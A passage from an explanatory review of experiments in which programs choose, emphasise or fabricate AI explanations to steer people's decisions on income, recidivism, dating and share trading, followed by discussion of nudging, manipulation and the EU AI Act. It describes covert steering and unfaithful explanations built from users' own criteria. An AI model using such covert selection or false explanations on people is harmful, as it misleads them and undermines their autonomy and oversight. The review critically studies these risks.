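| Recommendation alone | < 0.001 | Not significant | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| All comments at once | Not significant | < 0.001 | 0.014 | < 0.001 |
| Random order | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Order of importance | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.034 | < 0.001 |
| No AI advice | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Not significant | < 0.001 |

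For people without AI advice, "overreliance" is how often their own decisions matched wrong recommendations they never saw. Underreliance did not differ significantly between people who saw selected comments and any other group with AI advice. Selecting comments therefore mainly reduced how often people accepted wrong recommendations, without clearly making them reject more correct ones.

The most important comparison is with the recommendation alone, because that is what people would see if nobody had added comments. Selected comments significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation alone on the income task, but not on the recidivism task. This may be partly because, when the AI is wrong 38% of the time, cutting overreliance by 10 points adds only 3.8 points to accuracy, which is hard to detect with about 66 people per group. The accuracy advantage over comments shown in order of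 importance is also uncertain, since neither *p*-value would remain significant after a standard correction for making five comparisons per task.

People with selected comments read fewer of them. On income they read an average of 3.0 comments per case, compared with 4.9 for both random order and order of importance. On recidivism they read 2.5, compared with 4.7 for random order and 3.7 for order of importance. To check whether reading fewer comments explained the results, Li and colleagues ran a follow-up with 50 people per group on each task, in which everyone saw about the same number of comments. People with selected comments were still more accurate than those who saw comments in random order (*p* = 0.044 for income and below 0.001 for recidivism) or in order of importance (*p* = 0.032 and 0.012). They also overrelied significantly less than people who saw random order, but Li and colleagues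 report no significant difference from order of importance.

The follow-up is good evidence that brevity alone did not cause the improvement. However, it matched only the average number of comments, while the selection program could vary the number from case to case. It also had no group that saw only the recommendation, so it doesn't show whether selected comments work better than the recommendation alone on recidivism.

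### Arguments for and against the AI

Some of GPT-4's comments supported the AI's recommendation and others opposed it, so the program could choose arguments from either side. The table shows the share of selected comments that supported the recommendation.

| | Target matches the AI | Target differs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income, first comment | 66% | 5% |
| Income, all comments | 64% | 11% |
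| Recidivism, first comment | 64% | 23% |
| Recidivism, all comments | 69% | 15% |

The program mostly chose supporting comments when steering people towards the recommendation and opposing comments when steering them away, although nobody had given it this rule. But a designer could easily write the rule by hand, without a behaviour model. A program using it would look up the target, then show two or three comments on the appropriate side.

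Li and colleagues did not test this simpler program. In their other groups, the choice of comments did not depend on the target, so the selection program had two advantages over them, a second opinion about the right answer and a model of how people react. Together these improved decisions, but the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the behaviour model.

The target was also often wrong. On recidivism, 51% of first comments supported the AI when it was right, and 38% did when it was wrong. If support depended only on whether the target matched the AI, the target differed from about 32% of the AI's correct recommendations and 63% of its wrong ones. With an AI that is right in 62 of 100 cases, the program would steer people away from about 20 correct recommendations and 24 wrong ones. This rough estimate would help explain why selecting arguments did not significantly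 improve accuracy over plain advice. The researchers recommend a pilot study before using the method. If the combined prediction is no better than the AI's, they suggest steering people towards whichever is more accurate, the human or the AI.

The program sometimes chose arguments that a designer would not want to use. When the AI predicted a high income and the program's goal was to increase reliance, the three comments it chose most often were that a professional occupation, being male and working in the private sector make a high income more likely. To reduce reliance, it tended to choose comments about being young, divorced or less educated. The program used a person's sex as an argument even though its target was meant to be accurate. The researchers warn that someone with a biased target could select comments to make judges harsher towards particular groups, though they did not test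 this.

### True statements and false impressions

Li and Yin's program could present a short working week as a reason to expect a high income. A program that only selects comments can't do this unless someone has already written such a comment, and if every available comment supports the AI, it can't show the person an argument against the AI. This limits the designer only weakly when a language model can supply plausible arguments for either side.

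Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse a similar choice mathematically. In their model, an algorithm picks a few facts about a case to show a person, who can check that each one is true. They note that a designer with different aims could still deceive people by leaving out the most relevant facts. How far this works depends on whether people are "sophisticated" and consider why they are seeing these facts rather than others, or "naive" and take the facts at face value.

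For example, suppose there are seven comments, each equally likely to support or oppose the AI, and a program that shows three supporting comments whenever it can. A naive reader who sees three supporting comments assumes the other four are evenly split, and so expects five of the seven to support the AI. A sophisticated reader who knows the rule learns only that at least three comments support the AI, which happens 77% of the time, and so expects about four supporting comments, only slightly more than the 3.5 they expected before reading.

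Some people seem to be naive readers. In an experiment in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), senders tried to influence receivers by choosing which verifiable evidence to disclose, and some receivers partly neglected this selection. Participants in *From Text to Trust* had even less chance to correct for selection, because they would have had to work out the program's rule themselves.

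Selection can also help people who have time to read everything. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes, Guo and Spiess found that naive readers made better estimates from ten facts chosen separately for each home than from all 43 facts other than the price. Some true facts are misleading in a particular case, and the algorithm can leave them out. But the simulation had no human participants, and the algorithm's designer shared the reader's goal. A designer also needs to know a lot about the right answer to tell which facts are misleading.

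Selection and alteration also call for different checks. An auditor can show that some of Li and Yin's altered scores are false by comparing them with the AI's behaviour. But checking selected comments one by one may turn up nothing wrong, so an auditor would need a record of every available comment and which ones people saw. With that record, the imbalance in the table above would be easy to find.

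GPT-4's comments can also be factually true without faithfully explaining the AI's recommendation. Li and colleagues admit that the comments could make a wrong recommendation look better than it is, or hide a bias in the AI. They argue that this often matters little if the comments make people think and lead to better decisions. They also suggest asking several language models for comments so that people see more than one interpretation. That would protect readers somewhat, as long as no program then selects among the interpretations.

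### Showing the prediction openly

None of the groups in *From Text to Trust* saw the target decision, so we don't know whether showing it next to the AI's recommendation would have worked equally well.

The closest evidence comes from *Who Should I Trust* (2023), in which 289 people did the income task. Each participant first made 20 decisions alone and helped write rules describing how they decided. The researchers used these to estimate, for each new case, whether the participant or the AI was more likely to be right. They used the estimates in three ways and compared the results with those from two ordinary conditions.

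| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both estimates, displayed openly | 75.8% |
| The recommendation, but only after answering if the participant was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| An explanation, with the recommendation hidden if the participant was likelier to be right | 75.4% |
| The recommendation and the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| No AI advice | 72.1% |

The open display did about as well as the two that used the estimates without showing them. It showed who was more likely to be right rather than a combined prediction, but the two differ little on a yes-or-no task, because telling someone that they are more likely to be right than an AI that disagrees with them amounts to telling them which answer to give. The evidence is only suggestive, because the open display's advantage over showing the AI's confidence alone was not quite significant (*p* = 0.078).

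The researchers tried hidden methods because showing a doctor estimates that exaggerate their ability could make them falsely confident. But a hidden method would still rely on the same faulty estimates.

### An assistant that selects explanations for traders

When a system steers share trading, its target is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer, and a person's earlier decisions affect their later ones. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes X-Selector, a program built for this kind of task. Participants began with three million virtual yen and traded one Japanese company's shares for 60 simulated days. Each day they studied a price chart and entered an order. They then saw an AI's probabilities that the price would rise, fall or stay roughly level, along with explanations, and could revise the order.

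Nine explanations were available each day: three heat maps showing which parts of the chart mattered to the AI, and six sentences written by a version of GPT-4 that can read images. X-Selector could show any combination, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible displays. Its target was the number of shares suggested by a second program, which had learned by trial and error to make money from the AI's predictions. Participants never saw this suggestion. X-Selector chose the display *e* that minimised:

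| average number of shares the person is predicted to hold after seeing *e* − target number |

The behaviour model behind the prediction was fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.43 between its predictions and what people did.

The researchers tested X-Selector with 39 people in a period when the AI's three-way predictions were right 75% of the time, and with 35 people in a period when they were right 33% of the time, no better than guessing. With the accurate AI, X-Selector brought people's holdings closer to the target than showing all nine explanations or only those for the AI's most likely outcome. People also finished with more money. With the inaccurate AI, X-Selector did not bring people closer to the target, and they did worse than people who saw all nine explanations. Reading arguments for every outcome may have helped people doubt a bad prediction, and they lose that help when X-Selector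 leaves some arguments out.

Everyone in a given period traded the same shares on the same days, so each result depends on a single price history. A display that happened to encourage buying before a rise would look like good advice. X-Selector's participants also joined after the comparison groups had finished, so the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random.

### A robot that stresses some explanations

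A designer can also show everything and draw attention to part of it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot*, did this with a program called DynEmph. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Participants watched videos of a small robot reading out explanations for a rise, a fall and a level price. To stress an explanation, the robot raised its voice, swung its left arm and lit up the rims of its eyes. DynEmph could stress the explanations for none, one or two of the three outcomes, which gives seven options. It chose the option *e* that minimised the expected distance from the target:

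sum over all possible holdings *d* of P(person holds *d* | *e*) × |*d* − target|

DynEmph's formula can lead to a different choice than X-Selector's. Suppose the target is 300 shares. If the robot stresses the explanations for a rise, half of people will hold 200 shares and half will hold 400. If it stresses the explanations for a level price, 80% will hold 300 and 20% will hold none. The first option averages exactly 300, so X-Selector's formula scores it as perfect even though nobody holds 300. DynEmph's formula gives the first option an expected distance of 100 shares from the target and the second a distance of 60, so DynEmph chooses the second.

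Participants started with one million virtual yen and traded for 45 simulated days. The table shows their average profit.

| Explanations that the robot stressed | Participants | Average profit (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 7,900 |
| Those for the AI's most likely outcome | 38 | 8,700 |
| A random choice, weighted by the AI's probabilities | 88 | 15,200 |
| DynEmph's choice, with a learned target | 51 | 11,400 |
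| DynEmph's choice, with a perfect target | 53 | 26,300 |

The perfect target recommended buying only when the price was going to rise the next day, which no real program could know. Fukuchi and Yamada seem to overstate their result when they take the profit of 26,300 yen as proof that the method works when the target is good. The advantage over random emphasis is about 1.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. With the learned target, the realistic case, people earned slightly less than with random emphasis, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

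Individual traders also had a large effect on the averages. The 8,700 yen average excludes one person who made 221,000 yen, and including them would raise it to about 14,000 yen.

Following the learned target exactly would have earned 90,000 yen, far more than people made, so the target was good and the poor result came from people not following it. The researchers have not tested DynEmph with a bad target, and they acknowledge that they need to in order to learn whether people would avoid the target's mistakes.

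Emphasis can have a larger effect when it suits the individual. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 people to rank three shares with no objectively correct order. Participants then discussed the shares with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, without changing the recommendation or evidence. This raised the proportion who reconsidered their ranking to 59.2%, compared with 35.0% of the other participants. People felt more influenced but did not rate the AI's advice as significantly more correct or trustworthy. The study used no fitted behaviour model, so designers may not need one to make emphasis effective.

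### People who move against the advice

The average result for DynEmph hides large differences between people. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), the researchers returned to the 51 people whose robot had used the learned target, and sorted them by their trading patterns into four groups:

- **AI-aligned** (16 people) followed the target closely and earned the most.
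- **Cautious** (10 people) traded little and earned the second most.
- **Delayed** (14 people) broadly followed the target but were too slow when it fell sharply, which cost them money.
- **Contrarian** (11 people) did worst. In the first half of the simulation, their holdings tended to move in the opposite direction to the target.

The researchers call their approach Nudge-XAI because a nudge guides people's choices without restricting them. They see the variety as a sign that people remained free to choose. They also have a theory about the contrarians. When someone's holdings were far from the target, DynEmph tended to stress the same point day after day. If the price then moved the wrong way, the person may have concluded that the robot was pushing them towards bad trades and started to resist.

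This explanation is plausible but untested. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researchers choose, and they chose four. Some people also buy when prices fall and sell when they rise, whatever a robot does. The researchers could test the explanation by looking for the same pattern among people whose robot didn't emphasize anything.

There is older evidence that unwanted advice can backfire. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) described four possible snack bars to 130 students, two of them clearly better than the others. When an expert source recommended one of the better bars, 70.6% of students chose it, compared with 92.9% when the same source advised against it. Psychologists call this urge to resist a threat to one's freedom "reactance". Students who received the negative advice were also much less satisfied with the decision process. Each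 group had only about 16 students, and the advice came from a magazine rather than an AI.

In that experiment, the advice openly contradicted what people already thought. A robot that waves its arm at the same argument every day is nearly as obvious, but people who read a few selected comments may not notice that they are being influenced. Subtle steering is harder to detect, and for the same reason it could provoke less reactance.

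Fukuchi and Yamada suggest adjusting the emphasis to each person, making it weaker for contrarians and stronger for people who react too slowly. DynEmph's behaviour model already used each person's earlier trades, so it could in principle have identified a contrarian. But more than half of the people in its training data had seen random emphasis, which rarely stresses the same point for days, so the model had few examples of how people respond to persistent pressure. Even with a better model, the robot might keep steering contrarians. DynEmph chooses the emphasis that it predicts will bring a person closest to the target, so if the model predicted that someone would do the opposite of what the robot stressed, the robot would stress the arguments for selling to make them buy.

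## Explanations matched to a person's own criteria, and whether people accept them

Fukuchi and Yamada's robot would need records of how a particular trader responds to it to adapt its emphasis to that trader. A designer can also personalise an explanation using only decisions a person made alone. People may find a recommendation more reasonable if it comes with reasons they would have used themselves, even if the AI used different ones.

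*Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested this idea on 167 people. The experiment used the income and recidivism tasks described earlier and a third, in which participants predicted whether someone would want to date a person again. The researchers chose the three tasks as examples of objective, high-stakes and subjective judgements.

Even the subjective task can have right answers. In a related experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) took dating profiles from records of speed dates between 2002 and 2004. Participants saw details such as age, race, and ratings of attractiveness and shared interests. The right answer was whether the person had wanted to meet their partner again, which the records showed.

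### Blending two sets of criteria

Participants in Yang and colleagues' study first made decisions without AI. The researchers used these decisions to estimate each person's decision criteria, meaning how much weight the person gave each fact. One way to do this is to fit a weighted sum of the facts to the person's decisions, as Li and colleagues did for unaided decisions about diabetes.

In the main phase, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The recommendation was always the AI's own, but the explanation came from a blend:

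weight in the explanation = α × person's weight + (1 − α) × AI's weight

At α = 0 the explanation reflects the AI's criteria, and at α = 1 it reflects the person's. Each participant did 50 trials, ten at each of five values of α, and did not know the explanations had been adjusted.

Suppose the AI judges income mostly by weekly hours, with a weight of 0.8, and gives education 0.2. A participant does nearly the opposite, with 0.9 for education and 0.1 for hours. If the explanation highlights whichever fact has the larger weight, the blend works like this:

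| α | Education | Weekly hours | Highlighted fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | Weekly hours |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Weekly hours |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.450 | Education |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.275 | Education |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | Education |

The highlight switches once α passes about 0.43, so a gradual change in the blend can produce a sudden change on the screen. Above that value, the screen falsely presents education as the AI's main reason. At α = 1, the explanation contains no information about the AI's reasons and would look the same if the AI judged income by marital status.

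The method can also highlight facts that a participant would normally count against the AI's answer. Suppose the profile describes a graduate who works 20 hours a week. The AI answers "under $50,000" because of the short hours, while the participant would answer "over" because of the degree. If highlighting the degree makes the participant more likely to agree with the AI, they are probably not following the argument. They may take the highlight as a sign that the AI has considered what matters. Researchers could test this by separately analyzing the cases in which people first disagreed with the AI.

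Yang and colleagues' method needs only a model of how each person decides alone and the assumption that people accept reasons like their own. It never predicts how a person will respond to an explanation, so it doesn't need a behaviour model. The target decision is always the AI's recommendation, even when that recommendation is wrong.

### Agreement, trust and satisfaction

The researchers compared each person's agreement with the AI at each value of α with the same person's agreement at α = 0.

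| Task | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|
| Income | Significantly higher at α of 0.75 and above |
| Dating | Significantly higher at α of 0.75 and above, and also higher at 0.25 |
| Recidivism | No significant change |

On recidivism, people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied, especially at α of 0.75 and above, but their decisions did not change significantly. A researcher using only a questionnaire might have concluded that the steering worked. Yang and colleagues suggest that people stayed cautious because the stakes were high. They also warn that the extra trust could lead people to rely on the AI too much without realising it. That concern seems reasonable, but only a longer study could show whether the trust affects later decisions.

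The design compares each person with themselves, which is a strength because some people agree with AI much more than others do. The measurements are still noisy, because each person had only ten trials at each value of α, so a single decision changes their agreement rate by 10 percentage points. Three tasks and four values of α above zero also give twelve comparisons, so an isolated increase could be due to chance. This makes the increases at high α on two tasks more convincing than the increase at 0.25 on one.

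As with inflated confidence, getting people to agree with the AI more often makes them more accurate if the AI is usually right, but it doesn't make them any better at telling good advice from bad. Here the false explanation would also make the AI's mistakes harder to recognise.

Yang and colleagues also found that alignment made participants "more uniformly susceptible". This makes sense if people accept reasons that resemble their own, because the AI's real criteria suit only some people, while at α = 1 everyone sees criteria that suit them. This would make the display's effect more predictable for a designer.

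However, the effect may not depend on personalisation. Many people probably judge income in similar ways, so moving an explanation towards one person's criteria also moves it towards other people's. All five settings mixed the AI's criteria with the participant's own. Showing some participants another person's criteria would reveal how much the personal match adds.

### Filtering the AI's own reasons

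An earlier experiment also matched explanations to what people consider relevant, but its explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI that was right 85% of the time gave its answer, and LIME identified the ten words that most influenced that answer. The screen highlighted words that pointed to a positive review in blue and those that pointed to a negative one in red.

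The researchers then fitted a simple model to people's opinions about which words matter, and used it to grey out the highlighted words that people would consider irrelevant. For example, the AI had treated "this" and "to" as signs that one favourable review was negative. The selective version greyed out those words and left the more meaningful ones in colour.

In the first study, with 118 people, some participants got explanations based on their own opinions, which they gave either by listing important words freely or by agreeing and disagreeing with the AI's choices. Compared with people who saw ordinary explanations, both groups found the AI more useful and easier to understand, but the task more mentally demanding. Accuracy and overreliance did not change significantly. Listing words freely was a poor way to collect opinions, because people gave only 11 different words on average, mostly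 positive, compared with 52 from people who reacted to the AI's choices.

The second study had 161 participants and replaced individual opinions with the majority view of people from the first study. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, because the researchers had deliberately picked extra mistakes. In the two groups that saw randomly drawn reviews, the selective version did much better:

| | Ordinary explanations | Selective explanations |
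|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Underreliance | 6.4% | 4.9% |

The underreliance figures can be calculated from the other two rows, because the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews. People rejected more of its wrong answers and accepted slightly more of its correct ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all its advice.

Lai and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Many of the words behind the AI's mistakes were ones that no person would consider evidence, so greying them out weakened the case for the wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, greying out raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. When the AI was right, the share hardly changed (77.7% before and 79.2% after).

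The improvement would be smaller in ordinary use. If people accepted and rejected advice at the same rates but the AI was right 85% of the time, accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. Selective explanations did not help two other groups, who saw the fixed set of 20 reviews used in the first study. With about 40 people per group, it is hard to tell how much the result depends on which reviews people saw.

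Lai and colleagues used people's criteria to filter the AI's own reasons, so people could see when few sensible ones were left. Yang and colleagues gradually replaced the AI's reasons with the person's. If an AI relied on something absurd, the filter would grey it out, while the blend at α = 1 would replace it with a sensible reason. The tasks may also explain part of the difference, because people are probably much better at judging film reviews than strangers' incomes.

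The filter also has a drawback, which Lai and colleagues describe as a tension between selecting reasons and faithfully reporting how the AI works. Hiding the irrelevant words completely would make the display cleaner but the AI look more sensible than it is. Greying them out keeps the information on the screen. Lai and colleagues write that the aim is to help people process information, not to deceive them, and that people should control what they see.

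### What people said once they knew

After the main phase, Yang and colleagues told participants about the adjustment and asked whether such adjustments were acceptable and whether designers should disclose them. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% objected to the adjustment, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept adjusted explanations for subjective decisions, but they still generally wanted to know about them.

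These attitudes don't match the risks very well. People objected most on the recidivism task, where the adjustment did not significantly change their decisions. They were more tolerant on the dating task, where agreement rose even at α = 0.25. A policy that allowed steering wherever people find it acceptable would allow it in a setting where it works. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that acceptance doesn't make an adjustment safe.

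The survey also has limits. Participants had just learned that the researchers had misled them, which may have made them more critical. The questions concerned inaccurate explanations, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would think of a program that selected accurate ones. The survey covered only the people making the decisions. Defendants or loan applicants might have stronger views, since they would suffer from a mistake.

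Support for disclosure was nearly universal, but that leaves open what a designer should disclose and what effect it would have. Participants learned of the adjustment only after they had finished, so the experiment didn't test whether a warning would have reduced its influence. A general notice that the system "personalises explanations" might change nothing, because people could take it as a helpful feature. A notice that the reasons on the screen are partly the user's own and not the AI's would be much more informative, and might remove the adjustment's influence entirely.

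Warnings can also do harm. In the experiment on overconfident AI described earlier, people who learned about the overconfidence accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. Letting people see the original explanation next to the adjusted one would probably help more. Yang and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with a way to verify the explanation.

A doctor could agree in advance to explanations in a familiar style, knowing that the program would simplify them. It is less clear that anyone can usefully agree to false explanations, since agreeing doesn't help them recognise which reasons are false when deciding about a patient. In both cases, the patient hasn't agreed to the arrangement.

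### Nudging and manipulation

The best-known defence of steering people comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They call the setting in which people choose, such as the arrangement of food in a cafeteria, "choice architecture". A nudge is any part of that setting that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or significantly changing their financial incentives. The Cato Institute's *Some Noodging About Nudging* quotes a passage in which Thaler and Sunstein stress that people should be free to opt out. They also think it legitimate to influence people to make their lives "longer, healthier, and better".

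Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, argues that it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general, because choice architecture is unavoidable. Just as a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, an AI's explanation has to put one reason first, and any order may influence the reader. According to Sunstein, a convincing objection to a nudge is highly unlikely if its purpose is legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. He makes an exception for manipulation, particularly when people have not consented to it.

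Critics reply that deliberate influence is morally different from unavoidable influence. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives. It also argues that a nudge can be unacceptable even if it passes a publicity test, which asks roughly whether the people behind it could defend it in public. This criticism seems right for AI advice. Every list of reasons has some order, but a designer who searches thousands of displays for the one most likely to produce a particular decision is responsible for the result in a way that someone who lists reasons alphabetically is not.

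Scholars disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines an action as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) focuses on secrecy. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It considers the harm to the person's autonomy deeper than any financial loss.

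On this account, a manipulator can tell the truth and have good intentions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum imagine someone who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight. The person's friends know this and secretly agree to post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because the friends hid their influence, even though the decision was better by the person's own standards. If the friends had openly argued against drinking, the person could have considered their motives and decided how much weight to give them.

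These views give different answers about the kinds of steering in the experiments.

Suppose a screen shows all of the AI's real reasons, but lists first the ones that bear most on the answer that is probably right. Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudges fits this case well, because people can read everything and still disagree. On the secrecy account, whether this is manipulation depends on what people know about the ordering. The influence is no longer covert if the designer explains the ordering, but it starts to look like manipulation if the designer says nothing and counts on people to stop reading after two lines, even if the answer they are steered toward is correct. Robots that stress some explanations for traders fall in between, because the traders can see the emphasis but not the decision it is meant to produce.

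Yang and colleagues' blend at α = 1 is an unfaithful explanation. It fits the literal definition of a nudge because it leaves every option open, but it fails Sunstein's transparency condition. It is also clearly manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, because it gives people a false belief about the AI and exploits their readiness to accept familiar reasons. Someone who cares only about results could still defend it if it made decisions more accurate. Even then, the false belief may do harm later, when people have to decide whether to trust the same AI on a different kind of case.

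A true but selective explanation is the hardest case, because it may contain nothing false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, discusses how a single AI prediction can have several possible explanations. A designer can choose the most persuasive one. Selective reasons do engage reflection, so whether they engage it "sufficiently", as Sunstein's definition requires, is a matter of judgement. Whether the selection is hidden is easier to judge. People expect a lawyer to argue for one side and allow for it, but they may take an AI's list of reasons to be a fair summary.

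A practical test for all of these is whether people would respond differently if they knew how the program chooses what to show. If they would, the display depends on their not knowing. Putting the strongest evidence first would probably pass, while an explanation made from the reader's own criteria probably wouldn't. Researchers could run the test as an experiment by telling a random half of the participants how the program chooses. However, not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be hidden, and the test can miss open attempts at influence that still seem manipulative, such as an obvious attempt to make someone feel guilty.

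### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these distinctions into law. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. Someone sells it, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
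4. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to that person, another person or a group.

The rule applies even if the distortion is unintended, so a company could break it with a program set only to maximise agreement. The harm can also fall on someone other than the person whose decision is distorted, such as a good applicant whom a loan officer rejects because of a false explanation.

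Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if those systems distort behaviour and cause significant harm. The experiments relied on tendencies that most people share, so this rule would matter mainly if a designer aimed the same methods at a group such as elderly investors.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes that version as a draft. The version listed as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines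 on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The experiments were probably lawful under the Act. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines confirm that the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in the real world. The participants judged old records on a website and weren't deciding anyone's loan or bail. The table gives a plausible but unsettled reading of how the Act would apply if a company built the same methods into a product.

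| Method | Technique | Likely harm | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations optimised to increase bias | False reasons | Serious for applicants or defendants | Plausibly yes |
| Explanations blended with the user's criteria | False reasons | Depends on the decision | Possibly for loans, probably not for dating |
| Inflated confidence | Overstated accuracy | Possible whenever the AI is wrong | Unclear |
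| True comments selected to reach a target | Hidden selection | Depends on the target | Unclear, but more likely if the target is biased |
| Irrelevant words greyed out | All reasons still visible | Small | Probably not |

The bias experiment comes closest to meeting all the conditions because it combines false reasons, less fair decisions and a harmful target. Yang and colleagues' method uses deceptive explanations in all three tasks. But in the recidivism task, where a wrong decision could do the most harm, their experiment found no significant change in decisions, so a regulator would lack evidence for the fourth condition. In the dating task, decisions changed, but significant harm seems unlikely.

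Steering towards accurate decisions is harder to classify. If a program misleads doctors about an AI's reasons and they make fewer mistakes overall, most patients benefit. Some will still receive the wrong treatment because the program steered their doctors towards the wrong decision. The Act has no rule for weighing their harm against everyone else's benefit. A company could reduce its legal risk by using faithful explanations, which would also make the experiment's results easier to defend.

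Proving that steering changed a particular decision would often be difficult. Suppose a bank's new display raises loan officers' agreement with an AI from 60% to 70%. At least ten decisions in every 100 must have changed, but no rejected applicant could show that theirs was one of them. The words "reasonably likely" make harm easier to prove. To show that decisions changed at all, a regulator would need something like the randomised comparisons in these experiments, and usually only the company would have the data to make them.

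### Automation bias and human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act also addresses reliance directly. It covers high-risk systems, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that helps judges interpret facts and law. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. The Act calls this tendency "automation bias" and singles out systems that make recommendations for human decisions.

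Article 14 could therefore matter for displays that Article 5 doesn't ban, because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. An explanation built from a loan officer's own criteria makes the AI's output harder to interpret correctly and encourages agreement for a reason unrelated to whether the AI is right. Greying out irrelevant words fits the purpose of Article 14 better, since it helped people reject wrong answers while leaving the AI's reasons visible.

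The ban on manipulative techniques already applies, but the timetable for this article is less simple. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and justice. A company therefore has to check which date applies to its system.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people stay aware of overreliance, but it sets no limit on overreliance. A company might try to comply with a training session or a one-line warning to users. The experiments suggest that such steps would be a poor guide to how people behave. In Yang and colleagues' recidivism task, people's attitudes to the AI changed while their decisions did not. A regulator who wanted to know whether oversight works would have to measure overreliance and underreliance with the display the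 company uses.

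## Steering trust over a series of decisions

After each decision, people often find out whether the AI was right, and this changes how they treat its next recommendation. A display that works well for one decision can do harm over many if it makes people ignore later advice. A company that tests a new display for only one afternoon may miss much of its effect.

Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and exaggerated confidence makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to accept its answer. On average, this adds 0.20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04 correct decisions. But the AI has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the person may remember that it seemed sure. If such an error makes them 5 percentage points less likely to accept advice on each of the next ten questions, where the AI is right 80% of the time, they make 10 × 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 fewer correct decisions.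 The average loss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 correct decisions, three times the gain.

To steer a whole series, a program has to choose the display that maximises a total:

gain from this decision + expected gain from later decisions, given how this display changes the person

Researchers often use reinforcement learning for such problems. A program tries different choices, receives a reward when the outcome is one its designer wants, and learns which choices bring the largest total reward. This can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, far too many to run on people, so the program is trained on a behaviour model and tried on real people only at the end.

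### Practising on simulated people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used this method in three simple games. A program, called an adversary, controlled the rewards or the order of events. The results show that a program can use a learned model of people to steer a series of their choices. They don't show that it could do so by altering recommendations or explanations, because none of the games involved AI advice.

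For each game, the researchers followed the steering loop, starting from records of how people played when nobody was steering them. Their behaviour model was a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. They tested the trained adversary on new people from Mechanical Turk.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one of the squares, the target. Before each choice, it decided whether each square would pay, but it had to make each one pay exactly 25 times over the game. People saw only the result for the square they picked, and the adversary learned to assign the non-target square's rewards when people were unlikely to pick it. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% we would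 expect from squares that pay equally often.

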